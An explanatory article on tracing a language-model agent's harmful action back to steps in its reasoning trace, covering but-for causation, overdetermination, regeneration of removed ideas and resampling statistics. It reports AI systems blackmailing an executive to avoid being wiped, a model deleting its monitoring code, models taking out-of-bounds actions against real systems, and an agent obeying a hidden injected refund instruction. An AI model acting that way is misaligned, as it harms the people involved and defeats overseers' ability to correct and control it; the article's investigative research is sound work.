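# Overdetermination and redundant reasoning when tracing a language-model agent's action to its reasoning steps

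## Why removing a decisive step may change nothing

A language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time, with each fragment depending on all the text before it. A language-model agent is a language model with access to tools. Other software carries out some of what it writes as commands, so it can look up an order, send an email, run code or pay out money. Most current agents write out their reasoning in ordinary prose before and between these actions. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A sentence early in the trace can therefore affect everything after it, including the final action.

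People who investigate a harmful action try to follow it back to a step in the trace, usually a sentence. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences because they are more coherent than single tokens (words or pieces of words) and less likely than paragraphs to combine several reasoning moves. Its twenty mathematics traces averaged 144 sentences each. In an agent's run, tool calls and messages also count as steps, and a run can have dozens or even hundreds of them (*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, 2026).

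### Why investigators look for the step

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a running list from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has 44 cases so far in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. The log of such a run shows what the agent did but may not show why, and the right response depends on the reason. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate a model's motives, describes a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, perhaps trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape oversight, it will find a way round the filter, and the developer needs something more robust and more expensive.

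*Model Incrimination* recommends first reading the agent's trace for hypotheses about what drove the action, then testing them by intervention, because the trace does not always reflect what moved the model. Engineers who debug agents have a similar aim, which they call failure attribution. They look for the "decisive error", which *DCFA* (2026) describes as the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure. This definition assumes a counterfactual theory of causation, which is a fairly old idea.

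### The but-for test and an unauthorised refund

The theory is the but-for test, under which X caused Y only if Y would not have happened without X. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in tort and criminal law. It is appealing because we want to know whether the defendant's act made a difference, and the test checks this directly.

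An investigator can run this test on a language model, whereas with people it is a thought experiment. She cuts the trace just before the suspect step, puts something else in its place, and lets the same model continue to the final action. Each such continuation is called a rollout. A single rollout proves little because the model picks its words partly at random, so she generates the continuation afresh many times (resampling) and compares how often the action occurs with and without the step. David Lewis's account of causation allows for chance in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) reports his view that an event depends on a cause if the chance of the event would have been much lower without the cause.

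This example and its numbers are invented. A long-standing customer asks a shop's support agent for a refund that the shop's policy rules out. In sentence 3 of its trace, the agent writes that loyal customers may be exempted from the policy, but no such exemption exists. The idea does not appear again in the recorded trace, and some sentences later the agent issues the refund without authorisation.

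The agent issues the refund in 95% of rollouts when the exemption idea is present in the trace and in 10% when it is absent from the whole trace, so the idea matters a great deal. Suppose the investigator replaces sentence 3 with something harmless and lets the model continue. In 95% of these rollouts the idea returns in a later sentence and the refund usually follows, so the refund rate falls by only about four percentage points. If she takes that result at face value, she will report that sentence 3 contributed almost nothing to the refund.

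Real models behave this way, though the rates vary. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied four reasoning models in a scenario where an AI email assistant learns that it is about to be wiped and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 traces per model that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts for each sentence. Models often restated a key idea after it had been removed. When the researchers scored sentences by the effect of replacing each one, the different kinds of sentence looked about equally important, so the researchers could not tell from these scores what had driven the blackmail. When they counted only rollouts in which the removed content never reappeared, the sentences that laid out a plan stood out as more important.

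### Overdetermination and preemption

The rates 0.95 and 0.10 describe what tends to happen, but someone investigating one refund wants to know what happened in one run. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses smoking to illustrate the same difference. "Smoking causes cancer" is a general claim, whereas the claim that David's thirty years of smoking gave him cancer last year is about actual causation, the relation between particular events. The but-for test has trouble identifying actual causes whenever something else would have produced the same result without them. This can happen in two quite different ways.

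Suppose two fires start separately and reach a house together, each large enough to burn it down. This is overdetermination, in which two or more causes are present and each would have been enough alone. Removing either fire would not save the house, so by the but-for test neither fire caused the damage, which is absurd. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives a similar example, in which lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to burn down a forest, and counts both as causes. The NESS test does too, because it counts a factor as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions sufficient for the result. Courts reach much the same result. They hold both wrongdoers liable when each did enough to cause the harm, and they almost always hold a single wrongdoer liable even if the other sufficient cause was natural. Lewis, however, thought people had no clear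 judgement about such cases, which made them poor tests of a theory.

The other possibility is preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome and stops a backup that would otherwise have produced it. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone shatters it first, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test because the bottle would have broken without it. Billy's throw fails too, so the test doesn't distinguish the throw that broke the bottle from the one that had no effect. The law does distinguish them, holding the preempting factor liable but not the preempted one.

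Sometimes the backup never starts. Suppose two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second lowers his gun when he sees the first one fire. There is no second bullet to find afterwards, only the fact that the second man would have fired if the first had not.

### Repetition and regeneration in a trace

In the refund case, the backup is the later return of the exemption idea. This is regeneration, a form of preemption in which an idea that an investigator removed at one step returns later in a rollout. It is closer to the second assassin's case than to Billy's. The later statement is absent from the recorded run because sentence 3 had already stated the idea and the model continued from there. Only the rollouts show that the model was ready to produce it. Those rollouts don't make the refund overdetermined, because only one statement of the idea contributed to it in the recorded run.

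Repetition, unlike overdetermination, can be seen without running anything, because the same idea occurs at two or more places in the trace the agent wrote. Suppose the agent mentioned the loyalty exemption in sentence 3 and again in sentence 8. That might be overdetermination, if something in the customer's message prompted each statement separately and either alone would have led to the refund. It might instead be a chain, in which the agent wrote sentence 8 only because sentence 3 was already there. The text can be identical in both cases.

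A structural causal model makes the difference exact. Such a model consists of a set of variables and an equation for each that says how its value depends on the others. Let S be 1 if sentence 3 states the exemption idea and 0 if it does not, let L be 1 if a later sentence states it, and let R be 1 if the agent issues the refund. Rounding the invented probabilities to certainties, the original case needs two lines:

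L = 1 − S

R = max(S, L)

The first line says that the idea appears later only if sentence 3 lacks it, and the second says that the refund follows if the idea appears in either place. In the recorded run, sentence 3 contains the idea (S = 1), so the idea does not appear later (L = 0) and the refund follows (R = 1). Removing the idea from sentence 3 means setting S to 0 and recalculating the other values. L becomes 1, and R is still 1. The but-for test fails because changing S also changes L, which is enough to produce the refund.

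Only the first line has to change to describe the cases of repetition.

| Structure | Line for L | Recorded run | After setting S to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption: the idea returns only after removal | L = 1 − S | L = 0, R = 1 | L = 1, R = 1 |
| Overdetermination: the later statement arises independently | L = 1 | L = 1, R = 1 | L = 1, R = 1 |
| Chain: the first statement produces the later one | L = S | L = 1, R = 1 | L = 0, R = 0 |

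Sentence 3 passes the but-for test in the chain but fails it in the other two rows, where the rollouts look the same. Those two rows differ in the recorded value of L. If the investigator sets S to 0 in the preemption case and also holds L at 0, its value in the actual run, R drops to 0, which reveals the role of sentence 3. The Halpern–Pearl definition of causation generalizes this procedure.

The result also depends on what the investigator does with the text after the removed step. Deleting sentence 3 and leaving the rest of the trace unchanged amounts to fixing L at its recorded value. In the chain that value is 1, so the refund still goes through, even though the statement that now supports it came from the sentence she deleted. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports experiments of this type, which alter single steps and leave the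 surrounding steps intact. Models could still recover the correct answer from the other steps, which the paper attributes to redundancy in the reasoning. This is good evidence that traces contain spare support for their conclusions, but it doesn't show whether that support was independent of the altered step.

### Clearing the wrong step, blaming the wrong step

A step can score near zero even if the agent used it to reach its decision. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), which uses step removal to test whether models rely on their written reasoning, acknowledges that a model with several sufficient routes to an answer would look as if its reasoning were decorative, even if it reasoned through all of them. With *k* independent routes, removing one step disrupts at most 1/*k* of them. In the refund case, an investigator who rules out sentence 3 because of its score may look for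 a fault in the refund tool, or decide that the agent's reasoning has no bearing on its actions and stop monitoring it. The score correctly shows that removing sentence 3 would not have prevented this refund, but it does not show how the refund came about. To prevent the next one, she has to deal with whatever keeps leading the agent back to the idea.

An analyst can just as easily blame a step that did nothing, sometimes the last one before the harm. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a support agent that issues a refund because a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to do so. The call to the refund tool only carries out a decision that the agent made one step earlier. Resampling an early, irrelevant step can also mislead, because the model then rewrites everything after it, including the step where it decides. Suppose sentence 1 of the invented trace only restates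 the order number. If the exemption idea also appears in 95% of the rollouts from that point, sentence 1 gets the same score as sentence 3.

Reasoning steps that sound like motives are especially easy to mistake for the cause of an action. Some of the blackmail traces contained lines such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Macar and colleagues found that removing this content altogether had a negligible effect on whether the model went on to blackmail. They apply this result only to the written sentences and do not claim to have ruled out self-preservation somewhere in the model's internal workings.

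Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, revised a public account for a related reason. In 2026, some of its models broke into real systems during security exercises that were supposed to be closed off from the internet. In their traces, the models repeatedly called their surroundings a simulation, and the company at first reported that they had attacked because they believed this. It later said it should not have made such strong claims from the models' own statements alone. In one experiment, investigators edited a transcript of Claude Mythos 5 so that the target looked more real. At one point in the run, the share of rollouts in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took out-of-bounds actions at about the same rate, roughly 45%. The stated belief did have some effect, since a flat statement that the host was live on the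 public internet stopped the original line of attack, but the belief explained much less of the behavior than the traces suggested.

Both mistakes can occur in a single case. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) imagine a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else without checking. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. The bank would have rejected her even if her credit had been good. If she had been a man, it would have checked her credit and rejected her for that. The but-for test therefore finds that her gender was not a cause, although it was the actual reason for the rejection. SHAP, a widely used method that scores the inputs to a decision by how well they predict it, assigns about equal responsibility to her gender and her credit record, which the bank never checked.

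## Measuring one step at a time by resampling

To measure the effect of sentence 3 of the refund trace, an investigator has to decide what to replace it with, how many rollouts to draw and how to compare the results. Bogdan and colleagues developed a procedure for this, and Macar and colleagues later used the same kind of resampling on the blackmail scenario. The procedure measures the single-step effect, which is how much the distribution of outcomes changes when the investigator replaces one step and resamples everything after it.

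### From a sentence to a score

The researchers split the trace into sentences and, for each sentence, compare two sets of 100 rollouts. In one set, the model continues from a trace that includes the sentence. In the other, the trace stops just before the sentence, and the model writes a replacement and continues to the final answer. The replacement is therefore on-policy, meaning that the model could plausibly have written it at that point. Each set of rollouts is used twice, since those that keep sentence 12 also resample sentence 13. Even so, a trace of 144 sentences, the average in the study, takes about 14,400 rollouts.

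The model often writes nearly the same sentence again, and such a rollout shows little about what happens without that sentence. The researchers therefore filter the replacements by meaning. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and cosine similarity measures how close two lists are. A replacement counts only if its similarity to the original is below 0.8, which was the median similarity between removed sentences and their replacements. The filter therefore discards about half of the replacements overall.

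The last step compares the final answers in the two sets using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

P(a) is the share of rollouts that end in answer *a* with the sentence removed, Q(a) is the share with the sentence in place, and the sum runs over all answers. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and large if removing the sentence makes a rare answer common. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Bogdan and colleagues call this divergence the sentence's counterfactual importance. When only two outcomes matter, such as refund or no refund, the difference between the refund rates with and without the sentence is easier to interpret.

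### Forcing an early answer

An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues also tried this, sampling 100 forced answers at each position. They measured a sentence's forced-answer importance by comparing the answers just before and just after it. By this measure, the sentences that carry out calculations matter most.

A sentence may matter because of what it leads the model to work out later, but a model interrupted to give an answer never does that later reasoning. One problem in the study asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five hexadecimal digits take four bits each, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits. In sentence 13, the model sets out to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. In the resampled rollouts, the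 chance of a correct answer falls over sentences 6 to 12 and then jumps at sentence 13. The jump doesn't appear in the forced answers because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

Forcing an immediate action has one advantage in the refund case, because the agent can't write the exemption idea again. But it also removes every effect that works through later reasoning, which in an agent can include looking up the order or reading the policy.

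### Plans, doubts and calculations

The main experiment used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open reasoning model. Bogdan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and picked ten hard ones that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, 20 in all. They left out everything after the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer, because later sentences can't change the answer much.

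Sentences that plan, express doubt or backtrack had the highest counterfactual importance. They scored above recalled facts and calculations, although calculations made up about a third of all sentences. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern. This may be because the plan largely determines which calculations follow, so removing one calculation changes little.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, ran a similar test with 50 rollouts per step on small Qwen3 models, and their results only partly agree. When their smallest model reasoned at length before answering, the steps that most often changed the outcome of a correct response were calculations and expressions of uncertainty. They did not filter out replacements that resembled the original, and they scored the chance of reaching the same final answer, so some of the disagreement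 may come from the method. They also found that wording is a poor guide to importance. In one trace, two sentences questioning whether there had been an error looked almost interchangeable, but one had no effect and the other raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

An appendix to *Thought Anchors* uses "overdetermined" in its own sense, for a sentence that the preceding text constrains so tightly that the model keeps writing something similar in that position. Calculations and restatements of the problem were often overdetermined, while plans and doubts varied more. Without the filter, a score seems more likely to underestimate the importance of overdetermined sentences, because near-copies of the original pull the two distributions together. The appendix suggests that the score may instead overestimate their importance. Filtering out the near-copies solves this problem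 but leaves a smaller sample, and the researchers warn that estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ from the original.

For the refund case, the more serious gap is that the filter checks only the removed position. If the model writes something different there and states the idea two sentences later, the rollout passes the filter and counts as a case without the idea. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully handle independent sufficient causes.

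### How regeneration dilutes the effect

The refund rate is 95% with the exemption idea and 10% without it anywhere in the trace, so the whole-trace effect is 0.85. The idea also returns in 95% of the rollouts that start without sentence 3 (it is a coincidence that the two figures are equal). The refund rate after removal is therefore a weighted average:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.9075

This is 0.0425 below the original rate of 0.95. The general rule is:

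single-step effect = (1 − regeneration rate) × whole-trace effect

Here that gives 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425. Nineteen out of twenty rollouts in the removal set still contain the idea, so the investigator is mostly comparing rollouts that contain the idea with other rollouts that contain it.

The KL divergence falls by a factor of about 155, from 2.38 nats when the idea is absent from the whole trace to 0.015 nats when the investigator replaces only sentence 3, whereas the difference in rates falls by a factor of 20. For small changes, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the difference, so ranking by KL places a regenerating idea even lower than ranking by the difference does.

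The rule assumes that the regenerated idea leads to the refund as often as the original. If the refund instead follows in only 85% of the rollouts where the idea returns, the single-step effect rises to about 0.14, and most of that effect comes from the weaker restatement. If the returning idea always led to the refund, perhaps because it then appeared closer to the decision, the effect would be slightly negative.

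A second assumption, which may be false, is that rollouts where the idea happens not to return behave like rollouts where something prevents it from returning. A rollout that never returns to the exemption may contain the observation that the policy forbids the refund, and the refund rate among such rollouts could be well below 10%.

### How many rollouts it takes

With 100 rollouts in each set, the standard error of the difference in refund rates is:

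√(0.95 × 0.05 / 100 + 0.9075 × 0.0925 / 100) ≈ 0.036

An effect of 0.0425 is only about 1.2 standard errors from zero. A conventional test at the 5% level would detect it roughly one time in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the investigator needs this many rollouts in each set:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.9075 × 0.0925) / 0.0425² ≈ 570

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, called power. The 570 includes only rollouts that pass the similarity filter, so if half of the replacements fail, she has to draw more than 1,100.

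The cost climbs steeply as regeneration approaches certainty. The table keeps the other invented numbers fixed and varies only the regeneration rate.

| Regeneration rate | Single-step effect | KL divergence (nats) | Rollouts per set for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.85 | 2.38 | under 10 |
| 50% | 0.425 | 0.76 | about 13 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.17 | about 60 |
| 90% | 0.085 | 0.053 | about 180 |
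| 95% | 0.0425 | 0.015 | about 570 |
| 99% | 0.0085 | 0.0007 | about 11,000 |

Switching to KL divergence does not help, because its estimate can't fall below zero and so sampling noise pushes it upwards. Two sets of 100 rollouts with the same true refund rate would give an estimate of about 0.01 nats on average, which is hard to tell from 0.015.

An investigator who doesn't know in advance which sentence to suspect may have to test all 144 sentences of a trace. At the 5% level, she should expect about seven false alarms even if no sentence matters. Dividing the significance level by 144 removes most of these but raises the requirement for sentence 3 from 570 rollouts per set to about 1,400. Du and colleagues faced the same trade-off on traces with hundreds of steps, so they looked for lasting shifts in the outcome rate along the trace, which pools the evidence from neighbouring steps. They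 counted a step as consequential only if they were at least 95% confident that it moved the rate by more than 0.1. Sentence 3 would fail that test however many rollouts the investigator drew, because its true effect is less than half the threshold.

Dividing the score by 1 minus the regeneration rate recovers 0.85 on average, provided the assumptions above hold. The investigator can estimate that rate by counting how many of the rollouts she already has restate the idea. But the division also multiplies the standard error by 20, from 0.036 to about 0.73, so any one corrected score could be far from 0.85. Macar and colleagues instead resample repeatedly until the idea no longer reappears, and use the number of rounds as a measure of its resilience.

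*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which proposes a different method, objects that resampling takes a lot of compute, does not attribute each part of a trace to earlier parts, and is even less local than masking one sentence at a time. In resampling, the model rewrites everything after the removed sentence, so the score combines the sentence's direct effect with every indirect one. This combined effect is the right thing to measure for an investigator who wants to know whether a sentence changed the final action, but the rewriting also lets the model regenerate the removed content.

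### How much of a trace a model can do without

Dilution matters in practice because traces can contain a great deal of spare support for their conclusions, as Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*. They took 1,880 correct traces from four open reasoning models on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems). They cut each trace off after its first few steps and made the model answer. They defined the critical point as the smallest number of opening steps that gave the right answer, and counted everything after it as redundant.

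On average, between 61% and 93% of steps were redundant, depending on the model and benchmark. In six of the eight model-benchmark combinations, the median trace needed only its first step. One trace had 86 steps although the first already gave the answer. The rest re-derived it and discussed which kind of logarithm the question meant. The redundant share was lower for harder problems, but it was still between 46% and 85% at the top difficulty level.

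Some of this redundancy may be due more to the model's ability than to the trace. The test always includes at least one step, so it can't distinguish a useful first step from a problem the model could solve without writing anything. When GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, was given the same shortened traces, the redundant share dropped to between 31% and 60%. For Qwen3 on MATH-500, it fell from 91% to 31%.

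Zhai and colleagues also deleted single steps from finished traces and counted a step as critical if the answer changed without it. Across all the models, 205 of 11,549 steps were critical, or just under 2%. The rate was at most 8.9% for any combination of model and benchmark, and for DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K, none of the 698 steps was critical. How researchers alter a step seems to matter little. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* compares deletion with three other interventions on single steps and finds that their results are highly correlated.

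Zhai and colleagues attribute the large amount of spare reasoning that training produces to rewards that depend only on the final answer. In their mathematical model, a reasoner at each step can attempt progress, write filler or stop. An attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the reasoner earns a reward of 1 if it has at least *K* successes when it stops. There is no penalty for taking more steps. They argue that no policy with a finite average length can be optimal, because stopping always leaves some chance of failure that further attempts would reduce. On this view, long traces come from the reward rather than the particular model or training algorithm, and the remedy is to penalize length.

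The theorem is too strong, because a policy that keeps trying until it has *K* successes and then stops always earns the reward, with a finite average of *K*/*p* attempts. The proof doesn't cover this policy because it assumes that the number of attempts doesn't depend on their outcomes. The argument works better for a reasoner that can't tell whether it has succeeded, since it gains by trying again. It is at least true that when only the final answer is rewarded, restating an idea carries no penalty, so training gives the model no incentive to avoid it.

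### Deleting a step and resampling from it

The deletion figures do not measure how often a model regenerates a deleted idea. When Zhai and colleagues delete a step, they keep the rest of the finished trace and make the model answer immediately. Any repetition of the deleted idea remains, and the model cannot write any new reasoning. Resampling discards the later repetitions and lets the model write the idea again.

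In the equations for the refund case, only resampling lets the later statement respond to the change.

| Structure | After deleting sentence 3 from the finished trace | After resampling from sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption: the idea returns only after removal | No refund | Refund |
| Overdetermination: the later statement arises independently | Refund | Refund |
| Chain: the first statement produces the later one | Refund | No refund |

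Each method reveals a cause that the other misses, and neither works when two independent statements are both present. One response is to search for small sets of steps that suffice together. Deletion may not reveal sentence 3 as a cause in the recorded refund trace, even though it should in a case of preemption, because later sentences in real text can state the decision without repeating the reason for it. If sentence 7 reads "the refund can go ahead", deleting sentence 3 leaves that line in place and the agent will probably act on it.

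*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) describes a variant that replaces a step with a corrupted or incompatible one and then lets the model rewrite the rest. A step scores highly if the corruption repeatedly turns a successful trace into a failure. On ten questions, the average score was 0.41 before low-scoring steps were pruned and 0.88 after. The 0.41 is not directly comparable to the lower deletion results, because a false statement can mislead a model in ways that a missing statement can't.

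### Measurements on agents

All of these redundancy figures come from mathematics problems and open models, and Zhai and colleagues' figures cover only correct answers. An agent deciding whether to issue a refund has no proof to check, and its environment reacts to what it does. Newer work on agents finds plenty of repetition in recorded runs. According to *TraceLite* (2026), 41.75% of the tool outputs in GPT-5.6-Luna's coding runs shared text with another output in the same run. *CARE-PO* (2026) used a judge model to label unnecessary tool calls. Of the 183 runs with at least one such call, 166 included calls that brought no new information, such as rechecking a fact the agent had already established. These results measure repetition in the logs and don't show that the agent would have acted the same way without the repeated material.

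Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, took 47 failed runs of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and restarted the agent from successive points in each run, about 331 times per run. Language models acting as judges had marked the step where they thought each run first went wrong. The agent's chance of success did not drop at all at 64 of the 95 marked steps tested, and it dropped by 0.2 or more at only four. Where it did not drop, the agent might have made the same mistake again anyway, or the step might have been harmless, and success rates alone can't separate these explanations. The test could also miss moderate effects, because the standard error can reach 0.18 with as few as 16 continuations on each side of a step. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over many steps, with no single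 step accounting for half of the loss.

*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found mainly noise. It estimated 190 step effects for an agent that had to find the files relevant to a bug report, using eight continuations from each point. Only 5.3% of the effects were significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce, and none survived a correction for multiple tests. The replays took 12.7 hours. He, Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the variation lies between tasks, not between steps, and doubt that more replays would help much. The refund example suggests some caution about that conclusion, because eight continuations could not detect an effect of 0.0425, even if the idea behind it changed the refund rate by 0.85.

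Changing a single step can still have a large effect on an agent. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office where agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. After a failed run, another model chooses one action and a replacement for it, and the agent continues from there five times. As a control, which they call a paired placebo, the agent also continues five times from its original action, so that lucky recoveries don't count in favour of the replacement. On 62 failures, the best of 13 diagnosing models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control. Canale and Soulis had selected failures from which the agent recovered unaided only 3.5% of the time on average, and the diagnosing model chose its replacement to rescue the run. A high score therefore identifies a point where a good correction would have worked, which need not be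 the step that caused the failure.

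## Working out what a near-zero effect means

Resampling sentence 3 of the refund trace gives an effect of about 0.04, and the investigator has to decide what that number means. The sentence may be inert, meaning that it did nothing to bring about the refund. But the same number has four other possible explanations:

- The exemption idea returned later in the rollouts.
- The model had no real alternative at that point, so it wrote much the same sentence again.
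- The sentence made the refund more likely in one way and less likely in another, and the two effects cancelled out.
- The investigator drew too few rollouts to detect the effect.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. No single measurement shows that a sentence is inert, so she can only conclude this by ruling out the other explanations.

### What the existing rollouts can show

With 100 rollouts in each set, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −0.03 to 0.11. That includes both zero and an effect of ten percentage points. If an effect of that size would matter to her, she needs more rollouts before she can draw a conclusion about the sentence.

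She should also check how often the redrawn step differs from the original, which Mahale calls the change rate in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026). In his example, a tool call always copies the result of an earlier retrieval. Redrawing the call gives the same call every time, so its measured effect is exactly zero however much depends on it. A sentence that copies out an order number is similar. Bogdan and colleagues' similarity filter already gives a version of the change rate, the share of replacements that pass.

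If hardly any replacements differ from the original sentence, the investigator could write a different one herself and insert it, but that can produce another misleading zero. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into the blackmail traces, handwritten sentences had no effect on the model's plan 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for on-policy sentences. It is safer to draw many replacements and keep the rare ones that differ, or to test an earlier step where the model still had a choice.

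To check for regeneration, she can search the rollouts for later statements of the removed idea. Bogdan and colleagues have a helpful score, which is the chance that a given later sentence appears, in some wording, when the earlier sentence stays in place, minus the chance that it appears when the earlier sentence is replaced. In a trace where the model had to count the 4s in a book's page numbers, a sentence that added up the total lowered the chance of a later recheck of the hundreds place by 0.22.

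Preemption produces a strongly negative score of this kind. The exemption idea returns in 95% of rollouts without sentence 3, so if it never recurs with sentence 3 in place, the score is −0.95. In a chain, where the first statement produces the later one, the score would be positive, and for two independent statements it would be close to zero. The score depends on matching sentences by meaning, so it can miss a paraphrase. It also doesn't show whether the returning idea leads to the refund. To find that out, the investigator has to keep the idea out of the whole trace and measure again.

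### Blaming the latest step that has an effect

Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, addresses a different source of confusion. It can intervene on a run in five ways: resample the agent's action at a step, force a particular action, replace a tool's output, edit the text the agent sees, or switch to a different model from that step on. The agent then makes all later decisions anew.

To find the step responsible for a failure, the tool uses the first of these interventions. It keeps the earlier steps as recorded, resamples the step being tested and runs the agent to the end, repeating this many times. The effect is the share of these runs that end badly minus the outcome of the recorded run, which counts as 1 if bad and 0 otherwise. Shah reports a confidence interval with each effect.

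Redrawing a step also redraws every later one, so an early step that does nothing can seem to have an effect. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose confidence interval still excludes zero, reasoning that redrawing any step after it no longer prevents the failure. The rule correctly identified the decisive middle step in an artificial three-step model. For failures that require two steps together, the tool uses Shapley values instead.

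In that test, nothing after the middle step could bring the failure back. The refund trace is harder to interpret. Suppose that sentence 7 says the refund can go ahead, that the refund always follows when sentence 7 is present, and that sentences 4 to 6 make no difference.

| Agent redraws from | Refund rate if the idea never returns | Refund rate if the idea returns 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
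| Sentence 3 | 0.10 | 0.9075 |
| Sentence 7 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| After sentence 7 | 1 | 1 |

The tool computes the interval for the effect by bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling the observed results. The interval excludes zero only when about four or more rollouts end without a refund. If the idea never returns, 20 rollouts per step are plenty. About 18 of the rollouts from sentence 3 then end without a refund, compared with about one from sentence 7, so the rule picks sentence 3.

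With regeneration, only about two of the 20 rollouts from sentence 3 end without a refund, so the rule usually identifies no step. The investigator may respond by drawing 200 rollouts per step, which is enough to detect the effect at sentence 3 but also the 5% chance that the agent would have declined at sentence 7. The rule then picks sentence 7 because it comes later.

With 200 rollouts, the rule would pick sentence 7 even without regeneration, but she could hardly overlook a drop of 0.90 at sentence 3 beside a drop of 0.05 at sentence 7. With regeneration, the drops are 0.09 and 0.05, so nothing prompts her to look at sentence 3 again.

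### Fresh randomness and common random numbers

Mahale addresses the redrawing problem by controlling the randomness. A model uses random numbers to choose its words, and resampling normally draws new ones for every later step, so the new run differs from the recorded one partly because of the changed step and partly by chance. Mahale instead uses common random numbers, an old technique from simulation, in which the changed step gets a new draw but all later steps reuse the random numbers from the original run.

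Mahale compares the two approaches on an artificial chain of four steps. The retrieval *a* is a coin flip, 0 or 1. The tool call *b* copies *a* with probability 0.9 and reverses it otherwise. An idle step, a coin flip that affects nothing, comes before each of them. The outcome is:

y = 0.5 × a + 0.5 × b

In the recorded run, *a* and *b* are both 1, so *y* is 1. The last column of the table gives the direct effect, the effect of redrawing a step while holding all later steps at their recorded values.

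| Step | Effect with fresh randomness | Effect with common random numbers | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle step before the retrieval | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Idle step before the tool call | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh randomness, redrawing the first idle step also redraws the retrieval, so the average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5. Redrawing the retrieval itself lowers it by the same amount. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal on every run of this chain, so no threshold can separate the idle step from the decisive retrieval. With common random numbers, changing the idle step leaves the retrieval unchanged, so the idle step scores exactly zero.

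Much of this problem comes from comparing the rollouts with a single recorded outcome. Bogdan and colleagues instead compare rollouts that keep a step with rollouts that replace it. On this chain, their comparison would give 0 for both idle steps and a drop of 0.45 for the retrieval, even with fresh randomness. But it would still give sentence 3 a score of only 0.0425, slightly below the 0.05 for sentence 7.

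Mahale also ran Shah's rule on 60 runs of the chain, and it picked the tool call every time. A rule that chooses the step with the largest effect under common random numbers picked the retrieval on 52 of the 60. Mahale thinks the two rules identify different things, so he doesn't conclude that Shah's is wrong. Shah's rule picks the latest step with an effect, which is where the outcome became inevitable, while the other picks the step whose own action made the difference. An investigator who names a step should therefore say which of these she means.

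### Sharing randomness in practice

Common random numbers also make small effects easier to detect, because chance differences in later steps no longer add noise. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026), the variance of the estimated credit for an action was 934 times larger when the two replays of a step used independent random draws for the fire than when they used shared draws. The share of estimates below zero was 46.9% with independent draws and 0% with shared draws.

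Simulated fires are much easier to replay than language models, whose text can diverge after a single changed word. Shah considered common random numbers hard to apply for this reason and left them for later work. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) has since applied them to language-model agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. It ties each random draw to a turn, a line and a position within the line, so later turns get the same draws even if the changed turn is longer than the original. The method cut the share of decisions credited with the wrong sign from 21.7% to 6.9% and added about 2% to generation time.

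Surio and colleagues could do this because their search tool always returns the same documents for the same query. The refund agent deals with a customer, whose replies can't be reproduced by reusing a random seed. The software that runs the model can also make its output vary between runs. Mahale cites a test in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times with sampling randomness switched off and still produced 80 different texts. The texts differed because the load on the server changed how the software grouped its calculations.

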